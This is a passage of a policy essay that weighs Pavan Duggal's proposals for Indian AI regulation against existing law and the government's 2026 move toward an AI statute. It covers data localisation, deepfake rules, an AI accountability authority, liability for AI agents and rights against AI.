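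Localisation does even less to restrict training on public web pages. Anyone abroad can copy an Indian website, so keeping the original in India doesn't keep the information there. Duggal's other demand, that AI systems operating in India remain subject to Indian law, fits that case better. Whether it can be met depends largely on how far Indian statutes reach and whether courts can enforce them.

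India also has some powers of this kind already. The DPDP Act generally allows transfers abroad, but the government can restrict transfers to any country it names. The 2025 rules let it require certain large data handlers to keep specified kinds of data in India. These powers suit Duggal's worry about security better than a general duty would, because the government can use them for health or defence records, for example, without forcing every small business to move its customer list.

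Duggal's criticism is stronger on personal data than on copyright. The consent duties aren't in force, and even when they are, the Act will leave much of the web unprotected. A general requirement to store data in India would fix neither problem. He would do better to ask for an earlier start date and a clear rule on AI training.

### Deepfakes and misinformation

Duggal's clearest demand is for a new law that makes the use of deepfakes "a punishable offense". He made it in an undated interview with NDTV, where he said that loopholes in the law allow people to spread deepfakes and misinformation. The interview may predate the government's rule changes of February 2026, but he knew about the IT rules when he spoke to ANI in May and still thought India had not done enough.

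Several existing offences can apply to a deepfake. The IT Act punishes identity theft, cheating by impersonation and publishing sexually explicit material, and the criminal code covers defamation and some false statements that cause public disorder. Victims can also sue. In 2025 the Delhi High Court protected the spiritual teacher Sadhguru against AI fakes of his voice and image, and Tankha describes another case in which the court ordered the removal of pornographic fakes of an influencer.

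Some of these offences don't fit deepfakes well. Section 66E of the IT Act punishes capturing or publishing an image of a person's "private area" without consent. Tankha thinks it covers pornographic deepfakes, but a defendant could reply that the body in the picture isn't the victim's. The offence of publishing sexually explicit material avoids this problem because it applies no matter whose body is shown. But it covers publishing or transmitting the material, not just making it.

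The government first tried to deal with deepfakes through advisories to online platforms. In November 2023 it told them to remove reported deepfakes within 36 hours, although existing rules already gave them only 24 hours when the victim of a sexual or impersonating fake complained. In December it told platforms to warn users about prohibited content, and said that platforms that broke the rules could lose their safe harbour. In March 2024 it asked for labels on AI-made content and a way to trace anyone who altered them. As Tankha points out, an advisory does not have the force of a statute or a rule.

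The amendments of February 2026 replaced much of this with binding rules. They define "synthetically generated information" as AI-made or AI-altered audio or visual content that appears real. The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026) reports that the definition excludes routine editing, accessibility improvements and good-faith educational or design work. Platforms must take down such content within three hours when a court or competent authority flags it. When victims themselves complain about a sexual or impersonating fake, the limit is now two hours, down from 24.

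The rules also require services that let people make synthetic content to label it clearly and embed information that identifies its origin. Large social media platforms must ask users whether an upload is synthetic, check the answer by technical means and label the content if it is. The government has since proposed that the label on a video should stay visible for its whole length, so that viewers who join halfway or see only a clip would still notice it.

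These rules close an important gap by giving platforms a binding definition, a labelling duty and deadlines. But a platform that has three hours to act and could lose its safe harbour will usually remove the content without looking closely at whether the order is justified. A satirical video may be removed before anyone has considered whether it was lawful.

The rules don't cover text, so a false article written by ChatGPT doesn't count as synthetically generated information. They also do little about people who make deepfakes without using an online service. If a man downloads an image model and makes a sexual fake of a colleague on his own laptop, nobody has to label the picture, because no service is involved. If he posts it, he probably commits an offence, and the platform must remove it when the colleague complains. No offence clearly applies if he only keeps it, though the colleague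 might reasonably want the law to stop him before he posts it.

Duggal is therefore right that a gap remains, but an offence of using deepfakes would be far too broad. Taken literally, it would cover political satire, a dubbed film and an AI copy of a patient's lost voice. Tankha wants a law that distinguishes lawful from unlawful deepfakes, and suggests that some penalties could be fines. A narrow offence of making or sharing a realistic sexual fake of a real person without consent would protect the colleague without criminalising satire. Existing offences already cover most fakes meant to cheat or defame people, and the harder problem in those cases is finding whoever made them.

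## What laws and institutions does Duggal want, and how strong is the case?

Duggal wants India to pass a dedicated AI law and create a National AI Accountability Authority. In the May 2026 interview carried by The Tribune, he said the authority should make "all AI algorithms accountable to law" and give "effective remedies" to people harmed by AI. In September he also asked for rules on agentic AI (systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves) and for recognition that people have rights against AI.

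In the interviews, Duggal says very little about how any of this would work. The documents he launched at a forum in New Delhi on 14 May 2026 give more detail. Digital Terminal's *International AI Accountability Forum Concluded Successfully with Landmark Global AI Governance Resolutions* summarises them. The announcement calls the forum a "permanent multilateral institution" but doesn't name any country that has joined. The organisers included Duggal's law firm and AI Law Hub, according to Digital Terminal's *International AI Accountability Forum 2026 Set to Shape Global Discourse*. The documents are safest read as Duggal's proposals.

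### The authority

*From Guidelines to Law* (Pattanaik, 2026) describes a case that such an authority might handle. A widow in Hyderabad lost her subsidised rice because a computer system used by the state of Telangana confused her late husband, a rickshaw puller, with a car owner who had a similar name. Officials trusted the system, and she had to prove that she was poor. Thousands of other families lost their rations.

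Under Duggal's plan, the widow could presumably complain to the authority. He doesn't say whether it could restore her rice, award her compensation, or order Telangana to switch the system off, or whether a national body could give orders to a state government. In his Outlook India column *India's AI Legal Crisis* (2026), he calls for a dedicated authority to consolidate AI governance across ministries. That is a different job from hearing complaints, and a body that coordinates the government's AI policy may be reluctant to rule against a ministry.

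The forum documents fill some of the gaps by calling for mandatory impact assessments and a reversed burden of proof. Normally a person who sues has to prove that the defendant wrongly caused the harm. With the burden reversed, Telangana would have to prove that its system had not wrongly cut off the widow. This would help her a lot, because the state has the records and she can't inspect the program. But the rule needs a threshold, and the published summary doesn't set one. If a bank's software rejects 10,000 loan applicants and each can sue without showing any sign of a mistake, the bank has to defend 10,000 decisions, most of them probably correct.

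Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas, a law firm, has proposed something milder. Its *Reforming India's AI Liability Regime* (2026) recommends rules on disclosing evidence and would assign responsibility according to how much control each party had over the system. Duggal's standard is similar. At a later online meeting, he and the other participants adopted a text that places liability for AI agents on those who get the "principal benefit" and exercise "principal control", as Digital Terminal's *Global South AI Law and Governance Dialogue 2026 Establishes Structured Legal Framework* (2026) reports. But a shop may get most of the benefit from an agent that a software company controls, and the summary doesn't explain which of them pays.

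### Rules for AI agents

Duggal exaggerates when he says in the Outlook India column that the legal status of AI agents, including when they enter contracts, is "entirely undefined" in India. Section 11 of the IT Act attributes an electronic message to a person if it came from a system programmed on that person's behalf to operate automatically. If a grain wholesaler tells an AI agent to buy 500 sacks of rice and it orders 5,000, the supplier can therefore argue that the order is the wholesaler's. The wholesaler might reply that nobody programmed the agent to ignore its instructions, and the section doesn't settle whether the software company must cover the loss. Duggal is right that a statute could usefully answer these questions.

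Duggal argues that the more autonomy people give an AI system, the more accountable they should be for it. He proposes five levels of autonomy. Systems at level three and above would have to keep a tamper-proof log of their decisions for 24 to 84 months, and courts could use the log as evidence.

The log is probably the best idea in the documents. In the rice example, it would show whether the wholesaler typed the wrong number or the agent misread the right one. Without it, the two sides might argue for years. But an agent that manages someone's email could leave up to seven years of private correspondence in its log, which is hard to reconcile with the right to erasure in the DPDP Act.

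In September, Duggal told Chundawat that no country has a law specifically on agentic AI, and that Singapore has only voluntary guidelines. This appears to be right if he means a general statute for AI agents. IMDA (2026), Singapore's media and technology regulator, still treats it as an "open question" whether accountability changes as agents become more autonomous. *Governing AI Agents*, from CeRAI, a research centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, also finds no settled way to divide liability.

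The closest exception is Britain's Automated Vehicles Act. The European think tank interface explains that the Act shifts liability from the person in the car to the manufacturer or software developer once the vehicle reaches a certain level of autonomy. A self-driving car is arguably an AI agent, but the Act doesn't cover software that makes purchases, such as an agent that buys rice.

Existing law already applies to agents. The EU's AI Act covers systems with "varying levels of autonomy", which includes many agents, and courts can use ordinary contract and negligence law. Solicitors Journal's *Who is liable when agentic AI causes loss* finds that courts hold the people and companies involved with the technology liable. Duggal's claim shows that India could adopt a special law early, but it doesn't show that India needs one.

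### Rights against AI

Duggal compares these rights to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948. His own declaration has thirty articles, including rights to an explanation, to contest a decision and to a remedy. AI systems are not legal persons and can't owe anyone a duty, so a right against AI has to apply to whoever uses or supplies the system. Duggal seems to accept this, since he rejects the defence that "the algorithm did it".

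A right to an explanation and to challenge the decision would be the most useful part of the plan for the Hyderabad widow. According to Pattanaik, nobody explained the decision to her and no law required an official to review it. A quick review might have restored her rice without a lawsuit. Courts would find other articles of the declaration much harder to apply. It includes "cognitive integrity" and "intergenerational justice", and it is unclear what a company would have to do to violate either.

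### Are voluntary guidelines enough?

The government first responded to the problem with the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), issued by the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY). The Tribune's *AI Impact Summit 2026 India's AI Governance Guidelines anchored by seven sutras* (2026) lists their seven principles, or "sutras": trust, putting people first, preferring innovation to restraint, fairness, accountability, understandable systems, and safety, robustness and sustainability. The guidelines create no separate AI law and rely on existing statutes and institutions, as Mondaq's *India's AI Governance Guidelines* explains. In December 2025 the government told the upper house of Parliament that it did not need a single AI law at that stage.

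There is a good case for this approach. Indian courts have already dealt with invented citations and AI training without an AI statute. A new law could also burden small companies most. If four people in Pune make an app that recognises crop diseases, an impact assessment and an outside audit could cost them more than the app did, while a large American company can hire more lawyers. Jain (2026), in *India's AI Moment*, calls the fear of moving too fast legitimate. In March 2024, for example, the ministry told AI companies to get permission before releasing "unreliable" models, then dropped the requirement about two weeks later, after the industry objected.

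Duggal replies that voluntary rules fail where they matter most, because security and audits cost money and only careful companies will pay for them. This is a good argument. Global Voices' *India's race to adopt AI sparks a deeper question* (2026) supports it by pointing out that the guidelines don't require transparency or impact assessments, while police forces are already using facial recognition and predictive policing without sufficient legal protections.

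Duggal is less convincing when he says that people in India act only when the law forces them to, and that Indian business has a tradition of "regulatory workarounds". He gives no figures on how many companies follow the guidelines. If companies do work around rules, they will also try to work around a statute, so a great deal depends on enforcement. The main duties of the DPDP Act, for example, still aren't in force.

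Duggal's argument against copying foreign laws starts from a real problem. *The End of Algorithmic Colonialism* (2026) describes an AI system trained in one country, hosted in a second, sold by a company from a third and used by someone in a fourth, who has little hope of a remedy if it harms them. He says the EU's AI Act protects Europeans. The lack of a remedy is a reason for India to have enforceable rules, but it doesn't show that European rules would work badly there. India's own IT Act follows a United Nations model law on electronic commerce, and Duggal says he contributed to that Act. He also plans a model AI law for other countries in the Global South (broadly, the developing world) to adapt and pass.

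India might set the standard for those countries, since most of them have only non-binding rules, according to an index that Pattanaik cites, and a working Indian statute would give them something to study. Duggal also points out that 86 countries endorsed a declaration on responsible AI at India's February summit, though signing a declaration is much easier than passing a law. Even if other countries copied India's law, that wouldn't show it was good, because they could copy a bad law just as easily.

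### "Minimal regulation" and strict rules

In May, Duggal said that "over-regulation is going to overkill" and asked for minimal regulation with very clear rules, though he didn't want to leave AI to market forces. In September, Chundawat reported that he warned of serious risks without "stringent" regulation. The contrast is partly due to the reporting, since "stringent" is Chundawat's word. The May interview also took place at an event held by FICCI, an Indian business federation, where Duggal was discussing what trade bodies want.

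Duggal's positions in May show a bigger conflict. Six days before he asked for minimal regulation, he launched documents that would make countries accept thirteen obligations that few companies would call minimal, including impact assessments and a reversed burden of proof.

The two positions can be reconciled if the law has few rules for most AI and strict ones for a small group of systems. Duggal's scale of autonomy fits this approach, because it requires a log only at the higher levels. A dedicated law doesn't have to be burdensome either. Duggal's list of places with such laws includes Japan, whose 2025 AI law has no fines for companies. But he would have to drop his demand that the authority cover "all AI algorithms", which taken literally includes spam filters, and state which systems require an impact assessment. He is probably right that legal clarity encourages investment, but his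 proposals aren't yet clear enough to have that effect.

### From chatbot errors to superintelligence

In 2023 Duggal was warning auditors about invented data. By September 2026 his case for a law centred on warnings about artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. He told Chundawat that AGI might arrive "by the end of this year or early next year", and superintelligence within a few years after that. He had already published a book on superintelligence in October 2023.

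Duggal's forecast relies on remarks by Sam Altman of OpenAI and warnings by Elon Musk, and he gives no separate evidence for the date. AI has improved quickly enough that the forecast isn't absurd, but it will be hard to check because there is no agreed test for AGI and Duggal doesn't propose one.

Duggal calls for data localisation on grounds of sovereignty and national security, and this emphasis also changes the law's purpose. A law about sovereignty would mostly protect the Indian state from foreign companies and governments. The widow needs protection from her own state government, and such a law could give officials more power over AI without helping her. An Indian authority also couldn't stop a California laboratory from building a superintelligence. It could only restrict the system's use in India or demand information in return for market access.

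The government can do some of this without a new statute. Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026) reported in November that the government may ask sectors such as defence and aerospace to prefer Indian models and avoid the most advanced foreign ones.

### A rival proposal

Pattanaik also wants an AI Act, but would borrow the European method of setting duties according to risk. In practice, this differs greatly from Duggal's scale of autonomy. The Telangana system would probably rank low for autonomy, because it matched records and officials acted on the result, yet its mistakes took away people's food. The wholesaler's agent is far more autonomous, but its mistake costs money that the parties can recover in an ordinary lawsuit. A law based on risk would put the stricter duties on the Telangana system, which seems right. Autonomy is still a sensible reason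 to require a log, since nobody may be watching when an agent makes its decision.

Pattanaik would also hold the state to the same standard as business. Existing Indian rules mostly target platforms and private companies, and one ministry can issue or reverse them without a vote in Parliament. Duggal's documents mention policing and public administration, but only as subjects for separate national policies. His strongest language is about foreign companies, and one proposal would reverse the burden of proof only for foreign AI providers. That proposal would not help the widow if an Indian supplier had built the Telangana system. The best law would probably cover both the state and business, as Pattanaik proposes, and include the logs Duggal wants and a limited version of his rule on the burden of proof.

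### The government's move towards a law

The government changed its position during 2026. In April it set up the AI Governance and Economic Group, led by the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, to coordinate AI policy across ministries (IAPP, *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*). On 29 April, *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* (Aryan, 2026) reported that the group would argue for a single legal framework covering AI companies, including chatbot developers.

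In June Vaishnaw said that India might need a new framework because its IT law was written well before the rapid rise of AI. On 3 July S. Krishnan, the ministry's most senior civil servant, said that "probably the time has come to look at a separate legislation", according to The Pioneer. Krishnan thought existing law had coped with the early problems, such as deepfakes, whereas Duggal considers the IT Act "thoroughly inadequate". Nadkarni reports in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* that the government had begun consultations and drafting work by August.

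There is no evidence that Duggal caused the change. Vaishnaw didn't explain what prompted it, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026), and Aryan's report came three weeks before Duggal's May interview. Duggal's column came earlier, and a senior law ministry official spoke at his May forum, so some officials had probably heard his arguments. But they had heard similar ones from others. A 2024 bill had already proposed a statutory AI regulator, as Khatri and Singh explain in *The National Artificial Intelligence Technology Regulatory Authority (NAITRA) Bill, 2024* (2025), and HCAMag's *India proposes comprehensive AI ethics legislation* describes another AI bill that reached Parliament in December 2025.

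On 8 October 2026 Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within 30 days. Free Press Journal's *Govt Plans To Release Consultation Paper On AI Regulation Within A Month* lists the consultation paper's planned subjects as AI safety, deepfakes, psychological risks, skills and inclusive development, but doesn't list an accountability authority. On 23 October he said the risks of AI had crossed the threshold for a law, but promised the paper only in the "coming weeks", according to Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026).

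The consultation paper was still late on 6 December, when Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported the ministry's explanation. The government has not published a draft bill either, so nobody can yet compare its plans with Duggal's in detail.
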